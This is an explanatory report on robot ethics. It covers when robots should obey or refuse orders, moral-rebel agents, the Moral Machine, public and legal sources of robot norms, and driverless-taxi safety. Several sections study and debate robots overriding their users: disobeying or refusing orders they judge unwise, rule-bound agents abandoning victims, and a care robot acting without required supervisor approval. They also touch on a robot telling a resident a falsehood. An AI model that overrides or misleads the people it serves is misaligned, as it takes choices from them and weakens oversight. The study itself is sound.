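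The proof assumes the robot has the right list of features. Suppose a resident cares equally about how hot her tea stays and the memories attached to the cup, so both weights are 1. The scores are invented.

| Cup | Heat | Memories | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her late husband's chipped mug | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| New insulated mug | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Paper cup | 1 | 0 | 1 |

One morning, half asleep, she asks for the paper cup. A robot that has learned both weights brings the chipped mug instead, which leaves her 4 − 1 = 3 better off than if it had obeyed. Another robot has learned that she likes hot tea but has no feature for memories. When she asks for the chipped mug, it brings the insulated one, and the difference of 3 − 4 = −1 means she is worse off than if it had obeyed.

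The same reversal appeared in simulations. Robots with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than an obedient robot. Irrelevant extra features did no lasting damage and made robots more obedient, presumably because they gave them more ways to make sense of an odd order.

Milli and colleagues also found a way for a robot to detect that its list of features is probably incomplete. The robot obeys the first ten orders, for example, and checks each time whether it would have chosen the same action if that order were its only evidence. With one common method of inference, the actions should nearly always match. If they often differ, the list is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. Milli and colleagues recommend aiming in the long run for robots that decide when to follow orders, but making sure that today's robots err on the side of obedience.

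This advice applies to orders that affect only the person who gives them. The model measures success by her preferences alone, so it doesn't cover an order to hurt somebody else. It also doesn't count being overruled as a loss, though an adult may resent it even if she likes the result. A designer could add that resentment as another feature, but designers tend to forget features like this.

### Leaving a task to save someone

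An order that was proper when a person gave it can later conflict with something the robot meets on the way. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) compared five ways of handling such conflicts in a simulated search and rescue. A vehicle moves over a 20-by-20 grid with five victims and five hazard zones, and the user assigns it one victim to rescue. Nobody can save a victim who is still waiting after 45 time units. The vehicle holds two people and may notice other victims within five squares. Entering a hazard zone breaks a norm.

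The researchers ran every agent through the same 1,000 random scenarios, once with hazard squares taking six units of time to enter instead of one, and once without this delay. The last column gives the results without the delay.

| Agent | Stops for other victims? | Avoids hazards? | Assigned victim rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | 63.3% |
| Deontic | No | Yes | 81.1% |
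| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | Only if it can still save the assigned victim | Yes | 81.1% |

The utilitarian-deontic agent abandoned its assigned victim in many runs because it judged a detour by comparing the present situation with the one just after it had picked up the extra person. A nearby rescue raised the score immediately, while the assigned victim's death might come later and so not be counted. The dutiful agent also checked whether it could still reach the assigned victim in time. It rescued 1.54 people per run, compared with 1.36 for the utilitarian-deontic agent, so keeping its commitment did not mean saving fewer people overall.

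Some of that advantage probably comes from looking further ahead, not from commitment itself. But commitment also has a value the simulation leaves out. Whoever assigned a victim to the robot has probably sent nobody else to that person, and can't plan a rescue around a vehicle that may abandon its assignment.

The rule about hazards is harder to defend on this evidence. When hazards caused delays, avoiding them helped: the deontic agent rescued 81.3% of assigned victims, compared with 72.6% for the amoral agent. Without the delays, the deontic and dutiful agents lost roughly one assigned victim in five, while the amoral agent saved them all. The simulated hazards injured nobody, so in those runs the rule lost victims without protecting anyone. A real fire might destroy the vehicle and everyone in it, and a robot would need to weigh that danger against the victim's life instead of treating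 the rule as absolute. None of the five agents could radio the user that it had found someone else.

### Two requests, one robot

In public places, a robot often has to turn one person down because it is busy with another. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot guiding Alice, who has a small child and urgently needs a bathroom. Bob, who is elderly, interrupts to ask the way to the pharmacy.

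Each user has filled in a profile that ranks, from 1 to 5, how much priority different kinds of people should get. The ranks apply to everyone, so Alice's profile covers how she thinks the robot should treat elderly people as well as parents. The robot then simulates a negotiation between the users, representing each in turn.

1. It puts Bob's case to Alice's profile. She ranks elderly people at 2. Her own case scores 4 for the child and 3 for urgency, a total of 7, so the robot rejects Bob's offer on her behalf.
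2. It puts Alice's case to Bob's profile, revealing one fact at a time. Suppose it starts with the child. Bob ranks people with small children at 5 and elderly people at 4, so by his own standards Alice should go first.
3. The robot accepts on his behalf and carries on to the bathroom.

If neither side accepts, the robot falls back on a built-in rule such as first come, first served. Emergencies can override the negotiation at any time.

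Reichert and colleagues tested every pairing of ten fictional users in both roles, and the robot reached the expected decision in all 90 cases. In separate timing tests, decisions took about 1 to 1.6 seconds. But the researchers had worked out the expected decisions from the same profiles, so the result shows that the program follows its rules but is not evidence that people would accept them. Adding up ranks can produce odd results. Alice gives her highest rank, 5, to people with health conditions, but her ranks for a parent in a hurry add up to 7, so that parent would go ahead of someone with a heart complaint.

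The robot also has to tell Bob to wait. He would probably like a reason, but the reason is private to Alice, and the framework keeps users from learning about one another's conditions.

### A question that sounds like a yes

A robot can give the wrong impression before it accepts or refuses an order. If someone tells it to punch the student and two students are present, a typical dialogue system asks which one as soon as it detects the ambiguity, before any moral reasoning takes place. Even if the robot then refuses, its question has already suggested that it would punch one of them.

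Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, tested the effect of such questions on 58 people. Everyone watched a video presenting two computers as important laboratory equipment, then rated how permissible it would be for Pepper, a humanoid robot, to knock one over. Most thought it clearly wrong. Half then saw a person tell Pepper to inspect a computer, and the other half saw a person tell it to knock one over. In both videos, Pepper asked whether the person meant the computer on the left or the one on the right.

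When participants rated the action again, those who had seen the second exchange found it more permissible than before. Their ratings shifted about one standard deviation more than the other group's, which is a large effect. They also became more likely to think that the robot considered the action permissible. But only this group had heard a person ask for the damage, and Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the request itself could have caused the shift.

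Their next experiment, in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2022), helps to settle this. In it, 80 people watched an office worker tell Pepper to steal the cash box. Half saw Pepper ask whether to steal the green one or the red one, and the rest saw it say that it could steal neither because stealing was forbidden. Those who heard the refusal thought the theft less permissible. Since both groups had heard the same request, the robot's reply must have made the difference. But no group heard the request without a reply, so it is unclear how much the question weakened the norm and how much the refusal strengthened it. Both experiments recorded opinions just after a short video, and neither measured behavior or how long the effect lasted.

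The refusal came from a new program. Before the robot speaks, the program simulates every possible meaning of an order to check whether it is feasible and permitted.

- If no meaning passes, the robot explains what rules out each one.
- If one passes, the robot says that it assumes this is what the person meant, and does it.
- If several pass, it asks the person to choose, and mentions only those.

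Suppose a person asks a robot for "the vase" when there are two, one plastic and one fragile, and the robot has orders not to touch the fragile one. The robot says it will fetch the plastic vase and explains why it can't fetch the other. It could still be wrong, because the person might mean a third vase that the robot can't see. Jackson and Williams suggest that the robot wait for confirmation when a wrong guess would have serious consequences.

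### Wording a refusal

Improper orders are often also hard to carry out, which gives the robot two reasons to refuse. In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, Hanson, Briggs and colleagues showed 97 people videos in which someone tells a Nao robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping woman. The cup is empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. Participants chose the best of four refusals for each of three orders. In 89% of the 291 choices, they wanted the robot to say that the act would be wrong. They were almost evenly split on whether the robot should add that it would probably miss.

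The 2015 program could easily give the less popular answer because it checks whether the robot knows how to do a task before it checks whether the task is permissible. If a would-be burglar asked for help opening a safe, a robot that didn't know how would say so, as if it would otherwise help. A robot can check its abilities first to save time, but it should still look for a moral objection before it answers.

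A robot's tone when it refuses also affects how people judge it. Briggs and colleagues report an experiment in which Pepper taught two people the board game Battleship. While one was out of the room, the other asked Pepper either for a hint or to look for money in the absent player's wallet. The robot either asked whether the person should be making such a request or said outright that the request was wrong. Viewers thought the rebuke was too harsh for the hint and liked the robot less. They thought the gentle question was slightly too soft for the wallet, but this did not make them like the robot less to a comparable degree.

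A robot that refuses gently should still refuse clearly. In *We Don't Ask Such Things* (Mott, Smith and colleagues), 200 people judged a robot's replies to requests ranging from a prank to tampering with a colleague's pay. They rated how well each reply would deal with the request on a seven-point scale. Blunt refusals averaged 5.2 and formal, apologetic ones 5.1, while chummy replies averaged 4.6 and hints 4.1. The formal refusals also scored highest for appropriateness. Some participants wanted to know whether the robot would report the incident to a supervisor. A care robot's makers would have to answer that question before residents could speak freely in front of it.

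A well-worded refusal may not stop a determined person. Briggs and colleagues describe experiments in which a Nao robot protested, and eventually showed distress, when people told it to knock down a tower of cans it had just built. Between a third and a half of them gave up. For the rest, the robot obeyed after three protests. A hidden operator controlled the robot, so the experiments are evidence about how people respond to protest, not about a machine's moral judgement.

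### Obeying, overriding and asking

A harmful order can cause a permanent injury, while a refusal often causes only a delay. This is a good argument for refusing in doubtful cases if the injury would fall on someone who had no say in the order. It is much weaker if a competent adult is taking a risk with her own body. She knows things about her life that the robot's model of her preferences leaves out, and Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model is missing relevant features can do worse by disobeying.

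Refusing to help someone is usually milder than stopping her. If a robot won't fetch a resident's cigarettes, she can still get them herself, as long as she can walk. If she can't, and nobody else is around, the robot's refusal prevents her from getting them. Care robots will mostly serve people who depend on them, so they need stronger reasons to refuse than office robots do.

Asking a person can avoid both errors. The robot should usually start with the person who gave the order, because she may have misspoken or may not know about the danger, like the resident who can't feel that her bath is scalding. She can consent to a risk to herself but not to anyone else, so if the order endangers a third person, the robot has to ask that person or someone responsible for them. The question should also make the robot's objection clear. Jackson and Williams suggest asking "Do you really want me to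 knock over a computer?" instead of "Which one?", although they had not yet tested that wording.

A robot may be wrong to refuse, so people need a way to overrule it. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026), a person can override a refusal, which makes the robot deliberate again but does not guarantee that it will comply. If the order poses a serious risk to others, the override should come from a second person. Otherwise anyone could get their way by repeating the order, as people did with the tower of cans.

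Scheutz's home-care robot cannot reach its supervisor and has to decide alone whether to give a painkiller to a patient in agony. The case for giving it is strong, because the patient is asking for it, the risk is his own, and the robot knows that the drug is harmless. But the rule requiring a supervisor's approval exists because a robot can be wrong about what is harmless. How far its makers should let it act alone therefore depends on how often it makes that mistake, which they can measure before putting it in a home.

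## Whose moral standards should a robot follow?

A robot that refuses orders that would break a norm has to use somebody's norms. Briggs and Scheutz's robot refused to walk off an edge because of a norm its programmers had supplied, and nobody had reason to object to it. People are more likely to object when a robot decides whom to help first, or whether a resident's daughter can overrule the resident. Designers could take their standards from public opinion, ethicists, the robot's user, the local community or the law, and these sources often disagree.

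### Forty million choices about a crash

The largest attempt to find out what the public wants is the Moral Machine, a website launched in June 2016. Visitors saw a driverless car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups it should spare. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories.

Each session on the site had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the other 12 tested six characteristics of the potential victims: sex, age, fitness, social status, number, and whether they were people or pets. The site also varied which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether one group was inside the car, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Because these details varied at random, the researchers could estimate how much each one mattered on average.

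Visitors most strongly preferred saving people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones, so they saved the younger group about three times in four. They also favoured women, fit people and people of high status, though less strongly. They cared little whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, or whether the car had to swerve.

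Among the nearly 493,000 visitors who answered questions about themselves, age, sex, education, income, politics and religion slightly changed the strength of some preferences but never reversed any.

Differences between countries were larger. The researchers grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their preferences were, and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists mostly of Latin America, France and places with French links. The preference for saving the young was weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one, where respondents also had a weaker preference for saving people over pets. In MIT News, Awad called the main preferences "to some degree universally agreed upon", but said the degree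 varied.

Some of the differences correlated with conditions in the visitors' countries. Visitors from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of people who crossed the road illegally. Visitors from countries with more economic inequality were more inclined to save high-status characters.

### Preferences are not reasons

The visitors chose to take part, so they do not represent their countries. Awad and colleagues accept this, but reply that recruiting representative samples for so many combinations of features in so many countries would have been nearly impossible. They also point out that the clusters roughly match an established map of world cultures, which random or frivolous clicking would not have produced. This match is good evidence that the data contain real cultural differences, but weaker evidence of how strong a preference is in any one country, because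 people who play an online game about driverless cars may differ from others in their country.

The format also forced visitors to choose. They couldn't ask the car to toss a coin, and someone who thought age should make no difference still had to click on one of the groups, which counted as a preference. The scenarios assumed the car knew for certain who everyone was and who would die. The researchers call this technologically unrealistic but say they needed it to keep the project manageable. De Freitas and colleagues' wider complaint also applies here: such dilemmas are of little use to engineers.

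A deeper objection is that preferring a rule does not justify it. If visitors from unequal countries save executives before homeless people, their choice may only reflect the inequality they live with. Awad and colleagues agree that public preferences need not decide policy, but argue that policymakers have to know what those preferences are, because people won't buy driverless cars, or tolerate them on the roads, if they find the cars' ethics repugnant. This is a good reason to explain an unpopular rule carefully, but it does not show that the popular rule is right.

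### Do people judge robots and humans alike?

The Moral Machine collected answers to "What should the self-driving car do?" but not to the same question about a human driver. If people hold machines to a different standard, engineers can't simply copy the norms that apply to a person in the same position.

Bertram Malle, Matthias Scheutz and colleagues published the first direct comparison of how people morally judge humans and robots in 2015, based on two online experiments with 316 people. Participants read about a runaway train in a coal mine that would kill four miners unless someone switched it to a side rail, where it would kill one. The decision was made by either a repairman or an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot". Participants judged whether switching was acceptable, learned what the repairman or robot had done, and rated how much blame he or it deserved.

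*Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* summarises the findings of this study and a related one. People found the sacrifice more permissible for the robot than for the repairman. They blamed the repairman considerably more for switching the train than for leaving it alone, but blamed the robot almost as much for leaving it alone as for switching it.

Later experiments showed that this difference in blame between humans and robots depends on the robot's appearance and the story's wording. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz added drawings to the story and ran three studies, the first with 633 people. The difference appeared when the drawing showed a mechanical-looking robot but not when it showed a humanoid. Their laboratory had also found that the difference could disappear if the text described directing the train "toward the single miner" instead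 of onto the side rail.

Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, repeated the experiment in Japan, with 503 usable responses, and then ran a variant in Japan and the United States at the same time. People in the two countries differed somewhat in the norms they applied to robots. They also differed in their willingness to judge a robot at all. About 16% of the Japanese participants who read about the robot rejected it as a target of moral judgement or shifted the blame to its designers, compared with an average of 32% in earlier American studies. But people in both countries blamed robots more than humans for failing to intervene. Komatsu and colleagues suggest that people can easily imagine why a human would hesitate, and so excuse the hesitation, but find this harder with a robot.

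Not all studies have found the same result. PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* describes an experiment in which participants blamed an AI more than a human for diverting a trolley and thought its action less permissible. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, which covers the United States, Japan and Germany, describes the evidence on blame as mixed and strongly dependent on context.

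### The programmer in the picture

A robot's decision usually results from choices its designers made. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, tested whether reminding people of this changes how they judge the decision. They gave 1,002 American adults the mine story in four versions and asked whether diverting the train was permissible and whether it should happen.

| Whom participants judged | Permissible | Should happen |
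|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A repair robot programmed by the company's engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Participants judged the repairman and the plain robot similarly. Chen and Xie point out that this fits a 2025 paper by Malle's group, which found across thirteen studies that people apply similar norms to humans and robots in such dilemmas, and that the main difference is that they blame humans less for doing nothing. Chen and Xie's participants did not rate blame. They judged whether to direct the train toward the single miner, and similar wording had removed the difference in blame in Malle's laboratory, so their result doesn't contradict the earlier ones.

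Mentioning the engineers made people less willing to approve the sacrifice. The drop is clear compared with the plain robot, especially when people judged what should happen, and less certain compared with the repairman. Chen and Xie offer two explanations. People may find it harder to accept a sacrifice programmed as a standing policy than one decided in an emergency. They may also object to letting a machine make such a decision at all. Either way, if an engineer programs a robot to do what the public would accept from a human, the public may still reject the robot's behaviour after learning that someone planned it.

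The standard can also change with the type of decision. According to *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, people accept a human nurse's decision to medicate a patient by force but not the same decision by a machine. People accept it when either the nurse or the machine disobeys an order that would violate the patient's autonomy. Chen and Xie also cite work by Kneer and Viehoff, who found that when resources are scarce, people more often want an AI than a human to put fairness before the greatest total benefit. These findings matter more for a care robot than the train dilemma does, and they suggest that people would give the robot less freedom than a nurse to override a patient.

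### Letting the public vote

According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), Awad said that the Moral Machine was originally meant only to describe people's preferences, but he and some of his co-authors helped turn its data into a decision procedure. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues argue that if nobody can agree on the true principles of ethics, a machine can combine people's opinions instead, and they propose a four-step method for doing so.

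1. Voters compare pairs of outcomes. The researchers used 18.3 million comparisons by 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine.
2. A program learns a model of each voter. It describes every outcome x by 23 features, such as the number of girls or whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, and gives each feature a weight w. The outcome's score for that voter is s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … The voter's probability of choosing a over b is Φ(s(a) − s(b)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 0.5 gives 69%, and a lead of 2 gives 98%.
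3. The program averages the weights of all the voters, because a car could not consult 1.3 million models in a split second.
4. When the car faces a dilemma, it scores the available outcomes with the average weights and picks the highest.

The choice of voting rule hardly matters here, though it can decide an election. The researchers proved that the outcome with the highest average score wins or ties for first place under any rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support, as most familiar voting rules do.

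Averaging does not give every voter the same influence, though. In an example with invented weights, three voters must decide whether a car saves two adults or one child.

| Voter | Weight per adult | Weight per child | Score for two adults | Score for one child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Ben | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Chloe | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Average | 0.83 | 2.0 | 1.67 | 2.0 |

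Ana and Ben both lean towards the adults, but the car saves the child because Chloe's preference is much firmer. Some people will think this fair because she cares more, but the model infers firmness from how consistently someone answers, so a person who applies one crude rule will look firmer than a person who thinks hard about each case.

The average model picked the same winner as a fuller count of the individual voter models in 98.2% of test cases with two options and 95.1% with ten, so the shortcut in step 3 rarely changes the winner. These figures don't measure whether the winner was morally right or whether the voter models were accurate. Each voter had made only about 14 comparisons, and in the researchers' simulations, even 30 comparisons per voter gave the right winner only 84.3% of the time.

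Noothigattu and colleagues accept that visitors may have been poorly informed, and that voters perhaps shouldn't be choosing who dies based on sex or profession. They would use the vote only when no technical measure could avoid the dilemma and no legal rule could settle it, and they hope to add ethical principles that override the vote. Talat and colleagues' objection to Delphi, that an average of opinions is still only opinion, also applies to this system.

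The method looks better when the voters know the subject and are affected by the result. Some of the same researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, and the question was which organisation should receive each donation. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. The question also suited a vote because nobody's basic rights depended on the outcome and there was more than one defensible way to share the food.

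### Ethicists, users and neighbours

Designers could ask ethicists instead of the public. The Andersons did this and limited their robot to cases on which ethicists agree. This can work better than philosophers' reputation for disagreement suggests because, as Fisher and colleagues point out, competing moral theories can recommend the same action for different reasons. An ethicist who focuses on duties and one who focuses on outcomes can both tell the care robot not to scald anyone. In harder cases they disagree, and the designer has to choose which ethicist to follow as well as which principle. Awad and colleagues also object that even if ethicists all agreed on how self-driving cars should behave, their solution would be useless if the public refused to ride in the cars.

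Following the user's values seems right for decisions that mainly affect the user, such as how warm to keep her room or how often to remind her about pills. Owners could edit a robot constitution to suit themselves. But this approach fails when other people bear the risk. In 2016, Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan reported that Americans approved of self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, and wanted other people to buy them, but preferred to ride in cars that protected their own passengers. If every buyer chose the setting, the roads might fill with cars that protect their own passengers, even though most buyers would prefer that other people didn't have them.

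Local norms are the obvious source for a robot's manners, such as when to knock, how to address an old man and whether to clean its wheels before coming in. A company that ignores them may impose its own culture on its customers, a danger that Fisher and colleagues also raise. But local norms can be unjust. A robot that followed the preferences of the most unequal countries in the Moral Machine data would give rich people more protection than poor people, who would have had little say in the norm.

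Choosing a robot's moral standards raises an old dispute between moral universalists and relativists. Fisher and colleagues report Franz Dietrich and Christian List's definition of the two positions, which a programmer could use. A moral theory specifies which properties of an action matter in each context, and which combinations of properties are better than others. The theory is universalist if the same properties matter in every context, and relativist if they don't.

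Under this definition, a universalist robot can still behave differently in different places. If respect always matters, for example, the robot might show it by using first names in one home and titles in another. A relativist robot's moral standards would also vary by place. It might treat a family's wishes as a reason to overrule a competent adult in one country and as irrelevant in another.

The Moral Machine cannot settle whether moral standards are universal. Universalists can say that some cultures are mistaken about whose life counts for more, and relativists can say that even unanimous agreement would only be a coincidence among cultures. Engineers don't have to settle the question as long as they separate differences in how cultures show respect from differences in who they think deserves it. A robot can adopt local ways of showing respect at little risk. Letting the local culture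 decide who deserves respect is a much larger moral commitment, and the robot's makers should have to defend it.

### What the law requires

One advantage of law over the other sources is that it binds people who disagree with it and gives them a way to change it. In 2017 a German government commission on automated driving published 20 ethical rules. A year later, Awad and colleagues described the report as the first and only attempt to give official guidelines for such choices. Rule 7 puts human life above animal life, as the public prefers. Rule 9 forbids any distinction between victims by personal features such as age, which directly conflicts with the public's preference for saving the young. The rule leaves open whether a car may be programmed to reduce the number of people hurt, but it forbids those who create traffic risks from sacrificing people who are not involved.

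In 2021 Germany amended its Road Traffic Act to ban accident-avoidance systems in driverless vehicles from weighing lives by personal characteristics when the vehicle cannot avoid endangering one person or another.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to draw up safety principles for self-driving vehicles. The principles must aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". The Act does not list reasons that a vehicle is forbidden to use when choosing a victim. In 2025 the government said it planned to implement the Act in full in the second half of 2027.

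The two laws would often lead to the same behaviour. If a child and a pensioner step into the road together, German law forbids a car to take their ages into account, and a careful human driver would brake without thinking about their ages. But the German rule restricts the reasons that designers may build into the car, while the British standard compares the car's safety with a human driver's. A car could be safer than a good driver on average and still protect one group of pedestrians less than another. The German rule is better suited to catching such discrimination when it is deliberate, but it may be hard to apply to a trained system that contains no explicit weights to inspect.

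Chen and Xie's results also raise doubts about using a human driver as the benchmark. People seem to expect more of someone who programs a decision in advance than of someone who has to make it on the spot. A company that spent three years programming a swerve can't plead panic, as a driver might.

Both laws are about vehicles, and a care robot has to rely on more general ones. In England, for example, under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, making an unwise decision does not by itself show that a person is unable to decide. This protects a resident who wants a second glass of sherry. But the law still leaves a great deal open, and in many situations a robot could legally tell her that the bottle was empty when it wasn't.

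### When the people around a robot disagree

Suppose a resident asks a care robot to film her doing her exercises in the shared lounge, so that her physiotherapist can check them. The care home owns the robot and approves, because the recording would save the physiotherapist a visit. Two other residents are in the lounge and don't want to be filmed.

The two bystanders would be outvoted if enough of the staff took part, and they would also be overruled if the robot followed the user's values or the owner's. The robot does better if it considers what each person would lose. The bystanders object to a stranger watching them, the resident needs somebody to see her exercises, and the home wants to save a visit. If the robot films the resident in her own room, nobody has a serious complaint.

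The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed this idea into a theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Fisher and colleagues quote his best-known case, in which Jones is trapped under equipment in a television transmitter room and is receiving painful electric shocks. His rescuers can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. A machine that added up everyone's annoyance would leave him there if the audience were large enough. On Scanlon's view, the rescuers should instead compare Jones's complaint with each viewer's separately. No viewer loses nearly as much as Jones, so the rescuers should switch off the transmitter.

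Engineers can't require everyone to actually agree on a robot's moral standards, because the most stubborn person could then veto any proposal, and doing nothing also harms people. They would have to ask what people could reasonably reject, and somebody has to decide what is reasonable. A robot could roughly approximate this test by choosing the option whose worst-affected person loses least, which one term in the Munich car planner favors. But this rule gives no reason to save five people instead of one if all six would suffer the same injury.

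The approach is workable in a care home but much less so in a crash, when a car has a fraction of a second to act and every option is open to objection. People have to settle the rule for those cases beforehand, and the best they can hope for may be a procedure that everyone accepts even when they dislike its result.

Different disagreements in the same home therefore need different procedures. Residents and staff could vote on whether the robot serves breakfast by room number or by who wakes first, using much the same method the food charity used. They shouldn't vote on whether one frail woman may have a very hot bath, because she bears the risk. If she thinks the home's temperature limit is wrong for her, she needs a person to appeal to, and the robot should tell her who that is.

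## What have robots in public and at home shown?

Most robots that the public meets in late 2026 drive passengers, deliver food, clean floors or mow lawns. Their makers did not set out to give them moral judgement, but these robots share streets and homes with people. Their record shows what machines can do without moral common sense and where the lack of it causes trouble.

### What robots can reliably do

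The winning team in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge fully completed only 12.4% of its household tasks, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of AI. It scored about 26% with credit for partly finished tasks. The competition is based on 1,000 activities that people said they would like a robot to do. It took place in a simulator, although the report's highlights call these "real household tasks". RLBench, a set of shorter tasks on which the best system scored 89.4%, is also simulated. The gap between the two scores therefore reflects the difficulty of long, varied tasks more than the difference between a laboratory and a home.

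*Where Autonomy Works*, a February 2026 review by Rivière and Denain for the research group Epoch AI, covers evidence from real robots on 14 tasks, six of which follow.

| Task | Stage reached | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Picking warehouse items of varying weight and fragility | Commercial use | Over 99% reliable, according to roboticists |
| Delivering food | Pilot schemes | Works in small zones, but wheeled robots sometimes get stuck |
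| Folding basic laundry | Works in the lab | One company reports 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans |
| Tidying a bedroom | Works in the lab | Works in unfamiliar homes, but often not at the first attempt |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Serious limits in the lab | No robot does the whole job |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research | No general-purpose robot has made pasta or a salad |

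Robots do best where the surroundings are controlled or small errors don't matter. A robot can be 10 cm off course when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass. The review offers little direct evidence about care robots because none of its 14 tasks involves bathing, dressing or lifting a person.

Robots have improved quickly. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a roboticist says he set everyday challenges, such as turning a key and spreading peanut butter, that robots met within months. The robots had learned from people who operated them by remote control hundreds of times. But Rivière and Denain put the average success rate of one company's robots on these challenges at about 52%. In November 2026 Rachman and colleagues still described the more versatile robots as "glitchy".

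### Why 99% reliability is not enough

If a robot makes n movements a day and gets each one right with probability p, it will make n × (1 − p) mistakes a day on average. This calculation underlies the 100 daily mistakes that Rachman and colleagues warn of. The chance of a mistake also grows with the number of movements in a task. If mistakes are independent, the chance of completing k movements without any is pᵏ.

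| Success per movement | Mistakes in 10,000 movements a day | Chance of 50 movements without a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 a day | 60.5% |
| 99.9% | 10 a day | 95.1% |
| 99.99% | 1 a day | 99.5% |
| 99.9999% | 1 every 100 days | 99.995% |

The reliability a robot needs depends on how much harm its mistakes can do. Rivière and Denain describe a robot that folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with 99.4% success. It failed on about five napkins, which somebody could fold again. The same failure rate would be intolerable in a robot that lifts people out of the bath.

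Software mistakes are often not independent, because every robot running the same program may react to the same situation in the same wrong way. A company's robots can therefore have an excellent average record and still repeat one kind of mistake, as the driverless taxis did with school buses.

### The crash record of driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are the largest natural test of robots among the public. In 2025, Waymo provided about 450,000 trips a week in five American cities, and the Chinese service Apollo Go provided about 11 million driverless rides over the year, according to Stanford HAI. Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, and the company compares their crashes with those of average human drivers over the same distance.

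| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag inflates in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo counts its crashes, whoever was at fault, from the reports it must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. The figures for human drivers come from police records in the same cities and leave out motorways. Waymo's analysts adjust these figures for the districts where its cars drive most, and raise the injury figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report.

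Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% less common than in the human benchmark, and those that injured cyclists were 86% less common, so the figures show no sign of the shift of danger onto people outside cars that Hölzer warned about.

In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, found a smaller but still large advantage. Its researchers went through federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, and judged which of the rest an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. Their crash rate was 35% lower than that of human drivers in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

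Both comparisons have weaknesses. No other company publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate an equivalent rate for the rest of the industry. Waymo's figure for serious injuries is based on about three crashes. The human average also includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a car can beat it and still fall short of the "careful and competent" driver in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act. Even so, two different methods found a difference in the same direction, and it is too large for these weaknesses to explain easily.

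### Passing stopped school buses

American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be about to cross. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving round a stopped school bus. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation the next month. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 such cases and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travelled to and from school. NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had done so and whether it planned a recall.

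In December 2025, Waymo filed a recall of the software in 3,067 vehicles. It explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars have features to keep them from holding up "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. In August 2025, the company released software that predicted other road users' behavior in a new way. Using these predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. It then drove on to clear the path while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

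Perception is the least likely of the three kinds of failure from the bath example, because the car had detected the bus and begun to yield. It falsely believed that it was obstructing somebody, and it ranked two norms in the wrong order. Any driver who knows why school buses stop would see that this one was not waiting to get past. Waymo's engineers had given the car a rule that was sensible in one situation but overrode a more important rule in another. Scheutz described this difficulty with patching a robot's rules one at a time.

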